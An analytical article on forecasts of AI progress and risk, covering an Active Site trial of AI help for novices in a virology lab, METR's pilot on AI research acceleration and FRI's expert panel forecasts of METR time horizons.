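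Even with a century of data, researchers could not directly test the main claim, that matching virologists raises the risk fivefold, because they would need to compare the world with a similar one in which AI had not reached the threshold. The VCT date forecast is much easier to judge because researchers could measure the outcome within months, and they found that most participants were wrong.

It is also unclear what participants should believe now that models have met the condition. A participant who expected this after 2030 and is told to assume it happens in early 2026 will conclude that AI in general is advancing faster than she thought. Some of the increase to 1.5% may come from other abilities she would then expect by 2028, rather than from troubleshooting advice itself. But if she learns that ordinary chatbots have been beating the median virologist since February 2024, she may decide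 that the test is a weaker sign of danger than she thought.

A later survey gives some indication of which effect was stronger. After August 2025, when the VCT results were already public, Parry and colleagues asked their panel of 77 about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, with no fivefold rise. The panel put the risk higher, at 0.7%, if a future laboratory trial found that 25% of beginners with AI help succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it.

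Most of these people were probably not in the earlier study, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone failed to update as they said they would. FRI told TIME it planned to survey the original experts again, which could show whether each person's estimate had moved towards the figure they gave when the threshold was still hypothetical.

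## Forecasts of a laboratory trial of AI help for novices

Forecasters had expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test. But most members of a similar panel overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a real laboratory. Parry and colleagues had asked them to forecast the outcome of Active Site's randomised trial before the results were in.

### How the trial worked

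Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates and about half came from biology-related fields, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

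An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI before learning which group they were in.

The researchers told participants what to produce but not how. Participants had to find a method, work out what the equipment did and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

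The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Two other tasks, accurate pipetting and measuring RNA, did not count towards it.

In some ways the participants had an easier job than a would-be attacker. They had a fully equipped laboratory, and they could practise the steps separately without joining them into one project. But they had only eight weeks and were not allowed to study the tasks between sessions.

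### Results

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI having lowered the success rate, left it unchanged or doubled it.

The interval is wide because few people in either group succeeded. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed much higher success rates, based on pilot simulations.

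| Task | Assumed, internet alone | Assumed, with AI | Actual, internet alone | Actual, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the assumed rise in success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. But the internet group's actual success rate was 6.6%, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

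The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest to significance (p = 0.059). If AI made no difference to any of five independent tasks, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one would have a p-value that low. Among the 128 participants who kept up their attendance, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells and 63% of the internet group did, a significant difference (p = 0.025). People with AI finished this task about six days sooner on average.

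Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gave an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after low completion rates weakened their original one, so it deserves less weight than a planned test.

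The researchers also divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed each step in 21 cases. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. Still, AI probably helped modestly, mostly by getting people started and through the early stages.

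The researchers had expected AI to help most with assembling DNA, the only task on which the AI group did worse. The models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they didn't request the right ones any sooner. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong" (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*). An expert might have caught these errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile.

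### What the panel predicted

The table compares the median forecasts with the planners' assumptions and the result. The median biosecurity expert's forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

| Forecaster | Internet alone | With AI | Difference, percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8.2% | 16.2% | +8.0 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10.0 | 1.3 |
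| Whole panel | 12% | 27% | +15.0 | 2.3 |
| Trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The superforecasters made the closest forecasts for both groups. Their forecast of 8.2% for the internet group implied about six successes, and there were five. Their forecast of 16.2% for the AI group was too high. If each person in that group had a 16.2% chance of success, four or fewer would succeed in only about 0.3% of trials.

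A forecast for the AI group can be too high because the forecaster overestimated how many novices would succeed without AI or because she overestimated how much AI would help. The superforecasters were 11 points too high for this group, with 1.6 points from the first error and 9.4 from the second. The virologists were 35 points too high, with about 23 points from the first error and 11 from the second. The two groups were therefore about equally wrong about the effect of AI. The virologists did much worse overall because they expected nearly a third of novices to succeed without it.

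Virologists overestimated beginners, which is surprising because they know how hard the work is. They may have been thinking of the students they train, who have someone beside them to correct mistakes. The trial's planners also overestimated beginners, despite consulting experts and running pilot tests.

Before learning who was in which group, the researchers lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original level, because they had supplied too little DNA for the higher target. This could only have raised the success rates, so it can't explain why the forecasts were too high.

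### Whether superforecasters did best

The virologists' forecasts were closer on the ratio of success rates with and without AI. Their medians imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists' ratio also nearly matches the pooled model's estimate of 1.32 for the three core tasks.

The ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what a group expected, because the person with the median forecast for one condition may not have the median forecast for the other. Here is an invented panel of three:

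| Forecaster | Internet alone | With AI | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| Eva | 10% | 12% | 1.2 |
| Finn | 30% | 33% | 1.1 |
| Median | 10% | 20% | 1.2 |

Two of the panel's three members expect AI to make very little difference, and the median of the three members' ratios is 1.2. Dividing the median forecasts instead gives 20 ÷ 10 = 2, which makes the panel appear to expect a doubling. To compare how well the real groups predicted AI's effect, researchers would first have to calculate each person's ratio.

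The trial's ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the results. Three more successes in the AI group would have raised it to 1.4, close to the virologists' forecast, and six more would have raised it to 2.0, matching the superforecasters'. The trial therefore can't show which group better understood how much AI helps.

The evidence that superforecasters were better at predicting the success rates themselves is mixed. Parry and colleagues used t-tests and found no significant difference between superforecasters and the two expert groups combined, in either the AI condition (p = 0.24) or the internet condition (p = 0.73). But a t-test compares means, so a few very high forecasts from superforecasters could have hidden a real difference between the medians.

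The researchers also used a bootstrap, which simulates new panels by drawing respondents at random from the real one, with some people drawn more than once and others left out. In more than 75% of the simulated panels, superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Parry and colleagues call this ordering robust, but it may have differed in almost a quarter of the panels.

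The ranking of individuals favours superforecasters more strongly. Of the 15 people who scored best across the twelve questions with known outcomes, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts, and none was a virologist. Superforecasters made up 39% of the panel, so if accuracy were unrelated to group, ten or more of them would appear in the top 15 only about 2% of the time. The cut-off at 15 was arbitrary, although the researchers tried others.

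All this evidence comes from one trial in which success rates were lower than most people expected, so anyone inclined to forecast low had an advantage. The superforecasters' caution had hurt their forecasts of AI test scores in 2022. It may help more on questions about the effect of an intervention, since forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science, as Hong and colleagues point out. A forecaster who knew nothing about virology or AI could have used that pattern to lower her forecast.

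### How the result changed estimates of risk

Among the 65 panel members who answered the second survey, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six members lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

The fall is small compared with the panel's disagreement in the first survey. A quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. That range narrowed in the second survey.

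The median estimate of the 15 most accurate forecasters started lower, at 0.18%, and fell to 0.10%. This only weakly supports the lower risk estimates, because those who predicted the trial well still disagreed widely about outbreaks.

Panel members lowered their forecasts of the chance that novices could make a virus from start to finish much more than their forecasts of the chance of an outbreak. This makes sense, because an outbreak also depends on whether anyone wants to cause one and whether the authorities stop them. The researchers' definition of an outbreak also includes laboratory accidents, and help for novices may have little effect on those.

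### Why it helps to state an update in advance

The panel also estimated the risk under several possible results of a repeat trial in 2026. If the success rate was 25% with AI and 5% without, a fivefold uplift, the panel put the risk at 0.7%, about twice the original 0.3%. If half of the participants succeeded at the core tasks, the estimate rose to 1.3%.

Recording these answers beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. If the trial found no uplift, someone worried about AI could say that the participants used the models badly or that better models have since appeared. Someone less worried could dismiss a large uplift because the virus was harmless and the laboratory supplied the equipment. These objections are reasonable, but people can raise them all before the trial and allow for them in their answers.

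The answers must also be consistent with one another. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a trial will find a fivefold uplift. She would put the outbreak risk at 0.7% after that result and at 0.2% after any other. Her estimate before the trial should then be

0.2 × 0.7% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.3%

If the trial finds no uplift, she should lower her estimate to 0.2%. If she keeps it at 0.3%, she is raising her estimate on bad news without lowering it on good news. To justify staying at 0.3%, she would have needed to start at 0.38% (0.2 × 0.7% + 0.8 × 0.3%).

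The 30 people who didn't change their estimates were not necessarily making this mistake. A forecaster who was already nearly certain that AI would help very little had no reason to change her estimate. But a forecaster who had expected a large uplift, and who thought it would matter for outbreak risk, should have changed hers.

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote for METR (2026) that the advance predictions were a very useful reference point, because without them people could have called the result obvious after the fact. He also considers the novice success rate valuable in itself, because experts had disagreed about it. Knowing the rate will help them judge how much an uplift of, say, 15 percentage points in a later trial matters.

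An AI developer could also decide in advance which result would make it strengthen its safeguards. If no plausible result would change its plans, it could skip the trial and save the cost ($1.9 million for this one). A developer that ran a trial would still need to start building safeguards before the results arrived. Righetti notes that good safeguards can take months to develop, and that developers released four new frontier models while this trial was running.

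### Forecasts for repeat trials

After seeing the 2025 results, the panel gave a median forecast that 7% of the AI group would succeed if researchers repeated the trial with newer models in 2026, and 11% if they did so in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5% for 2026 and from 8% to 15% for 2030.

The 2026 forecasts are surprisingly close together. Four successes among 77 people is consistent with a true success rate of about 2% to 13%, so the trial left the rate uncertain even for the 2025 models. The panel's median forecast for the AI group had been 27% a few months earlier, and it may have moved too far towards a noisy result.

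Active Site says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that it is committed to repeating the trial, and Righetti recommends running such trials about every six months. No repeat appears to have been published yet, so the 2026 forecast remains untested.

The best newer evidence comes from the old trial's chat transcripts. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle for participants. It also shows that AI advice became more accurate between the mid-2025 models and those of 2026. If bad advice caused many of the failures, newer models could help novices considerably more, and 7% may be too low.

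But better models will not help as much if beginners can't get good answers from them. Hindustan Times reports that novices using AI scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about half of what the latest models scored on their own. The novices may have used older models, which would explain some of the gap. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

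A repeat of the same size could show that the panel was badly wrong, but it could not confirm a forecast of 7%. If the true rate were 7%, a group of 77 would usually have between two and nine successes, or 3% to 12%, a range that also includes the 2030 forecast. Nineteen successes, or 25%, would be clear evidence that the panel's forecast was too low. To have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 11% from one of 7%, researchers would need about 290 people in the AI group, nearly four times as many as in 2025.

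## METR's pilot study of forecasts that depend on evaluation results

The panel that forecast Active Site's laboratory trial also said what it would conclude from several possible results of a repeat trial. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) devoted a study to questions of this kind, and METR published it in August 2025. They asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what would happen if AI systems passed certain tests of research ability.

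Some economic models predict that AI agents able to do AI research would compress many years of progress into months, but other researchers doubt the effect would be that large. Researchers can therefore agree on an AI system's test score and still disagree about what it implies for the speed of progress. Developers face the same problem when they set thresholds. In 2025, Anthropic made the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" a separate capability threshold from the ability to automate entry-level research.

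### What counts as a threefold acceleration

METR measured progress in effective compute. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. METR chose a hypothetical expert panel to compare the models because the usual measure, how well a model predicts text, doesn't capture improvements from later stages of training, such as those behind reasoning models.

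The main question was whether any two-year period before 2029 would match the growth of the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would require, on average, a year's worth of the earlier progress every four months.

The increase is enormous, but nobody knows its exact size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of growth in training compute and of gains from better algorithms. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and estimates of the yearly gain from algorithms include threefold and tenfold. Multiplying the lower figures gives 12-fold growth a year, which compounds to about 3 million-fold over six years. Multiplying the higher ones gives 50-fold a year, or about 16 billion-fold over the same period. Whoever resolves the question will have to choose a baseline before deciding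 whether a later period has matched it.

Anthropic's 2025 threshold used the same base period but required only two years' worth of growth in one year. Six years' worth of growth in two years would include at least three years' worth in one of them, which would also meet Anthropic's threshold if METR and Anthropic measured growth in the same way. In that case, to be consistent, a forecaster must give models meeting Anthropic's threshold before 2029 a probability at least as high as her answer to the pilot's question.

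### The forecasts

Participants first gave a probability with no assumptions. They then gave others on the assumption that AI had reached various research milestones by 2027.

| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI scores above human level on RE-Bench | Little change | Little change |

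The experts did expect it to matter a great deal if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, they thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, although some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The experts apparently saw a big difference between AI finishing a month-long project and AI replacing the people who choose the projects.

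Both groups thought physical computing power was unlikely to grow much faster than before. They considered post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main training, the most likely source of rapid acceleration. A threefold overall acceleration would therefore require software progress to speed up by more than threefold. If computing power and software contributed equally to past growth and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software progress would have to run at five times its old rate, since the average of one and five is three.

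Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that once AI had fully automated AI research, software progress would initially run 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. A fivefold speedup is well within that range. But an AI system that can finish a month-long project may still be far from fully automating AI research, which could explain why the experts reacted so differently to the two assumptions.

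### Choosing which evaluation to build

Many participants already expected AI to reach the top human level on RE-Bench's day-long tasks by 2027. One called a score of 1.4 "very likely", and another gave it at least a 50% chance. A forecaster who is nearly sure that AI will pass a test has already allowed for that in her estimate, so she would change it very little after a pass.

An evaluation informs a forecaster only if she is unsure of the result and would change her mind because of it. As with the outbreak estimates, her probability of acceleration has to equal

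P(acceleration) = P(pass) × P(acceleration if pass) + P(fail) × P(acceleration if fail)

The last term can't be negative, so

P(pass) ≤ P(acceleration) ÷ P(acceleration if pass)

If a person's answers match the superforecasters' medians, the highest probability she can give to AI passing the month-long test is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 44%. She can go that high only if she thinks acceleration is impossible without a pass. If she gives a pass a 25% chance, her probability of acceleration after a failure should be (0.08 − 0.25 × 0.18) ÷ 0.75, or about 4.7%. The experts' medians give a limit of 0.20 ÷ 0.205, or about 98%, so they are consistent with almost any probability of a pass.

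The same reasoning gives a way to compare evaluations before anyone builds them. Knowing a test's result lowers a forecaster's expected Brier score by

P(pass) × P(fail) × (P(acceleration if pass) − P(acceleration if fail))²

The table applies this to a forecaster who starts at 8%. The 18% is the superforecasters' median. The other figures are invented or calculated from invented ones.

| Test | Chance of a pass | Acceleration if AI passes | Acceleration if AI fails | Expected fall in Brier score |
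|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects | 25% | 18% | 4.7% | 0.0033 |
| Easy test | 90% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 0.0002 |
| Very hard test | 1% | 30% | 7.8% | 0.0005 |
| Unrelated test | 50% | 8% | 8% | 0 |

The month-long test is clearly the most useful of the four, but it removes less than 5% of her uncertainty, given that her expected score without any test is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.074.

It could still be worth building if it changed a decision. The hypothetical laboratory in the cost-loss example starts preparing when the probability of a crossing exceeds 10%. If the laboratory applied that rule to acceleration and relied on this forecaster, it would start preparing after a pass on the month-long test but not after a pass on the easy test. If it relied on the experts instead, it would already be preparing at 20%, and a rise to 20.5% would not change its decision.

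### Why the medians need care

The 44% limit applies to individuals. A group's medians can break it even when every member is consistent, just as the ratio of two medians could mislead in the laboratory trial. Here is an invented panel:

| Forecaster | Chance of a pass | Acceleration if AI passes | Acceleration if AI fails | Acceleration overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 60% | 5% | 1% | 3.4% |
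| Hugo | 20% | 18% | 5.5% | 8% |
| Iris | 70% | 40% | 10% | 31% |
| Median | 60% | 18% | 5.5% | 8% |

Each person's last figure follows from the other three. The group has the same medians as the superforecasters, 8% and 18%, but its median chance of a pass is 60%. A single person whose estimates matched the first three medians would have to put the chance of acceleration at 13%. So we can't infer from the 44% how likely the real superforecasters thought a pass was.

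The tiny change in the experts' median forecast, from 20% to 20.5%, is also hard to interpret. They may have expected AI to manage month-long projects anyway, or thought that some other obstacle, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, would still slow progress. Individual experts may also have moved a lot in opposite directions without changing the median much, since it is the midpoint between the fourth- and fifth-highest of the eight answers.

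METR concluded that seeing whether AI can compete with people on month-long projects would resolve most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration. If AI passed this test, the gap between the groups' medians would narrow from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters would raise their forecasts. But METR reported no forecasts for a failure. If we treat each group's median as the forecast of one person who puts the chance of a pass at 25%, a failure would lower the superforecasters' forecast to 4.7% and leave the experts' at 19.8%, widening the gap to 15 points.

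A test might also fail to settle the argument because people who expect fast progress and people who expect a plateau can both explain away evidence against them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports this from a July 2025 workshop for AI researchers, policy specialists and forecasters. If AI did badly at operating a computer, those expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools. Those expecting a plateau could say, if AI automated more research tasks, that those tasks had been the easy ones.

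The month-long test would also be difficult to build. Toner and colleagues knew of benchmarks for AI engineering and running experiments, but none for coming up with research ideas or directing a research programme. A realistic test of those skills would probably need entire codebases, datasets and records of past experiments. Companies keep most of this material private, and developers may already have trained their models on what is public. RE-Bench is much more practical, but the pilot suggests that an AI system passing it would change few people's minds.

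### Disagreement about extreme events

The two groups disagreed much more about what AI might do to society. METR asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For each event, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%.

The gap between the two groups remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Both raised their estimates by similar ratios, but this added little to the superforecasters' very low estimates. If both tripled their estimates, for example, a superforecaster would go from 0.3% to 0.9% and an expert from 20% to 60%.

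The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use massively. The superforecasters were split on whether the acceleration implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would cause such events, because they expected physical and technical barriers to slow it down and people to intervene.

Participants who made different assumptions about AGI were in effect answering different questions, so some of the gap may come from the wording. The rest concerns what happens after AI becomes good at AI research, which a test of research ability can't settle. Toner and colleagues found a similar split at their workshop. Some participants thought that AI capable of automating AI research would succeed at most other things too, while others expected it to need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and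 error, in each field. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how much data AI systems need to learn an unfamiliar task. That could be a more useful evaluation for the dispute over extreme events than another set of research problems.

Neither group's estimates deserve much weight. Global energy use has never doubled or halved in a year, so no historical record supports the experts' 18%, and ten superforecasters are too few to establish that the risk is below 0.5%. METR called its results suggestive and wanted to investigate why the groups disagreed before running a larger survey.

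### Evidence on acceleration since the pilot

FRI has since put related questions to a much bigger group, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round from late 2025 about coding scores, hiring, company valuations and data centres. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a later round that included questions about catastrophes caused directly by AI. The pilot's most useful feature was that it showed how a given evaluation result would change the forecasts, and neither summary reports this.

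Cunningham, who works at METR, and colleagues calculated in September 2026 whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in computing power or human staff. They found that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using its models, or about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

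The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, so the true return may be further below the threshold. They also think the return is rising. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that productivity gains have not reached the level needed but are probably approaching it.

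Neither conclusion answers the pilot's question, because a one-off jump could triple the rate of progress for two years and then fade, while a self-sustaining acceleration could take years to reach threefold. Cunningham and colleagues list the pilot's forecasts among the best evidence for acceleration, but those are the opinions of 18 people in 2025 and add nothing to later measurements. Measuring effective compute directly is also difficult, because there is little public data on training compute since 2024. Anthropic's declaration that it had met its own research threshold doesn't help much either, because the company based it partly on what it expected of future models.

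The pilot's deadline may have affected forecasts as much as the proposed mechanism did. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The last two-year period that could count in the pilot runs from the start of 2027 to the end of 2028. If progress continued at its old average rate until mid-2028, the final six months would have to bring four and a half years' worth of growth, nine times the old rate. A forecaster could therefore consider a threefold acceleration likely by 2031 and still give 8% for the period before 2029.

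## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and METR's time horizon

METR's pilot recorded the views of 18 people at one point in 2025. In June of that year, FRI began surveying a much larger group about AI roughly once a month, and it plans to continue for at least three years. The group, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), includes 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

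FRI wanted the kind of expert a government would consult. It drew up lists of highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy organisations, but most people on the lists did not take part. Only 57 of the 1,640 people listed from industry had completed a survey when FRI published its first results. FRI reweights the answers to match its original lists, which doesn't change the main conclusions. But weights can only correct for characteristics that FRI has recorded. If the engineers who expect the fastest progress are also too busy for surveys, the panel will forecast progress that is too slow, even after reweighting.

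Panelists are paid partly for accuracy, under scoring rules that, like the Brier score, reward honest forecasts. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

### What repeated questions add

When two separate surveys give different medians, people may have changed their minds, or different people may have answered. If ten sceptics skip the second survey, the median can rise without anyone changing their forecast. Surveying the same people both times rules out this second explanation.

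The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) first did this in spring 2026, with a question about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panelists spread their probability over a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with their answers from nine months earlier. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups.

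Some individual changes were much larger than these small average changes. About 15% of participants moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. Two surveys that did not track individual participants would have shown only the net change.

With enough repetitions, FRI could also find out whether panelists react too slowly to news. A forecaster who has taken account of everything she knows can't predict which way she will next revise her estimate, so a group that revises upwards wave after wave has probably been underreacting. One upward revision doesn't establish this, since nine months of surprising news could have the same effect.

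### How fast the panel expected the time horizon to grow

METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, that people have also completed, and records how long the people took. It then estimates how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, lists GPT-5's 50% horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon as 25 minutes.

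Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, FRI asked its panel for the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes log₂(3.4 ÷ 1.5) = 1.18 doublings, and there were 8.4 months between the start of the survey and the end of the year, which gives 8.4 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 7.1 months per doubling.

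That is considerably slower than the recent trend. In May, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate it would double twice in 8.4 months and reach about 6 hours. The growth from GPT-5's 25 minutes in August 2025 to 1.5 hours in April 2026 also implies a doubling time of about four and a half months. This comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks in between.

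The model with the 1.5-hour horizon came out before the survey, so the trend calculation should arguably start earlier. If it came out two months earlier, a 4.2-month doubling time would give 8.3 hours by the end of December, and the experts' forecast would imply a doubling time of nearly nine months. But there is a similar delay at the end of the period, because METR needs time to test new models. If the two delays are equal, they cancel out and the estimate is still 6 hours.

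On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year. If the horizon grew from there at the experts' implied rate, it would reach about 6.6 hours by the end of December, or about 11 hours at the UK institute's rate.

Some of the jump may be measurement error, because the model with the highest score is more likely than others to have had a lucky result. But FRI asked for the longest measured horizon, so forecasters should have expected luck to push it up.

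A better reason to expect slower growth was that the early gains were easier. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models from 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who suspected this could reasonably have given less weight to the earliest part of the trend. But GPT-5 was already near the end of the easier range in August 2025, and the horizon kept growing quickly afterwards.

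### The forecasts for eight-hour tasks

FRI also asked when a model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The table's last column shows how slowly the horizon would have to grow after 2026 to match both median forecasts, counting to the end of the forecast year.

| Group | End of 2026 | Doubling time until then | Eight hours reached | Doubling time from 2027 |
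|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 | 20 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 | 39 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 | 93 months |

All three groups' medians imply that progress will slow sharply at the end of 2026. Few panelists probably had a specific reason to expect this. More likely, they answered the first question by looking at the latest score and the second by thinking about how hard a full day's work is. Asking about the same trend in two ways exposes the inconsistency. FRI could show panelists the growth rates their answers imply before they submit them.

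The inconsistency may be less serious than it looks. As in METR's pilot, the medians may come from different people. Panelists may also have allowed for the chance that METR would stop measuring, in which case a model could have the ability years before anyone recorded it.

The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, whereas in FRI's first surveys the experts had tended to expect more progress where the two groups disagreed. The Mythos result supports the earlier date. Starting from 3.1 hours, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027 even if it doubled only every seven months.

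### Whether METR can still measure the answer

METR was running out of hard tasks before FRI asked its question. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its expanded task set as "nearly saturated". If a model solves almost every task, METR can tell that the model's time horizon is long but not how long. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon METR estimated at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

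The 80% horizon is easier to measure because it is shorter. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and an answer between 3 and 11 hours falls below that limit. But few tasks have been available even at these lengths. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in METR's original set, and all three of the panel's medians for 2026 are in that range.

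METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain, because they use only the times of successful attempts, even for tasks that many people fail. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts lengthens the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. This would raise Mythos's 80% horizon to between 4.0 and 4.6 hours, above all three medians, without any improvement in the model. Doubling times, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Organisers who want to know whether forecasters understand the pace of progress could therefore ask by what factor the horizon will grow, measured by the same method throughout.

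On 20 November, METR released a new version of its chart. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new tasks make it easier to measure strong models, but time horizons based on them may not be comparable with the 1.5-hour baseline. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

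FRI can probably still resolve its question. The Mythos reading means the answer will be at least 3.1 hours, unless METR revises that reading as it has revised earlier ones. The exact answer may depend on which version of the chart FRI accepts. If one version showed 7 hours and the other showed 5, people who had forecast 6 would get different scores depending on the version used, but the median expert's forecast would be too low in both cases.

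Like other benchmark forecasts, even a correct time-horizon forecast gives a safety team only indirect warning of a threshold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and has goals that a computer can't score. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

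### Five problems out of fifteen

The panel had already underestimated progress on a coding test. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel to predict the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, FRI reported that GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted. FRI concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated progress on three tests.

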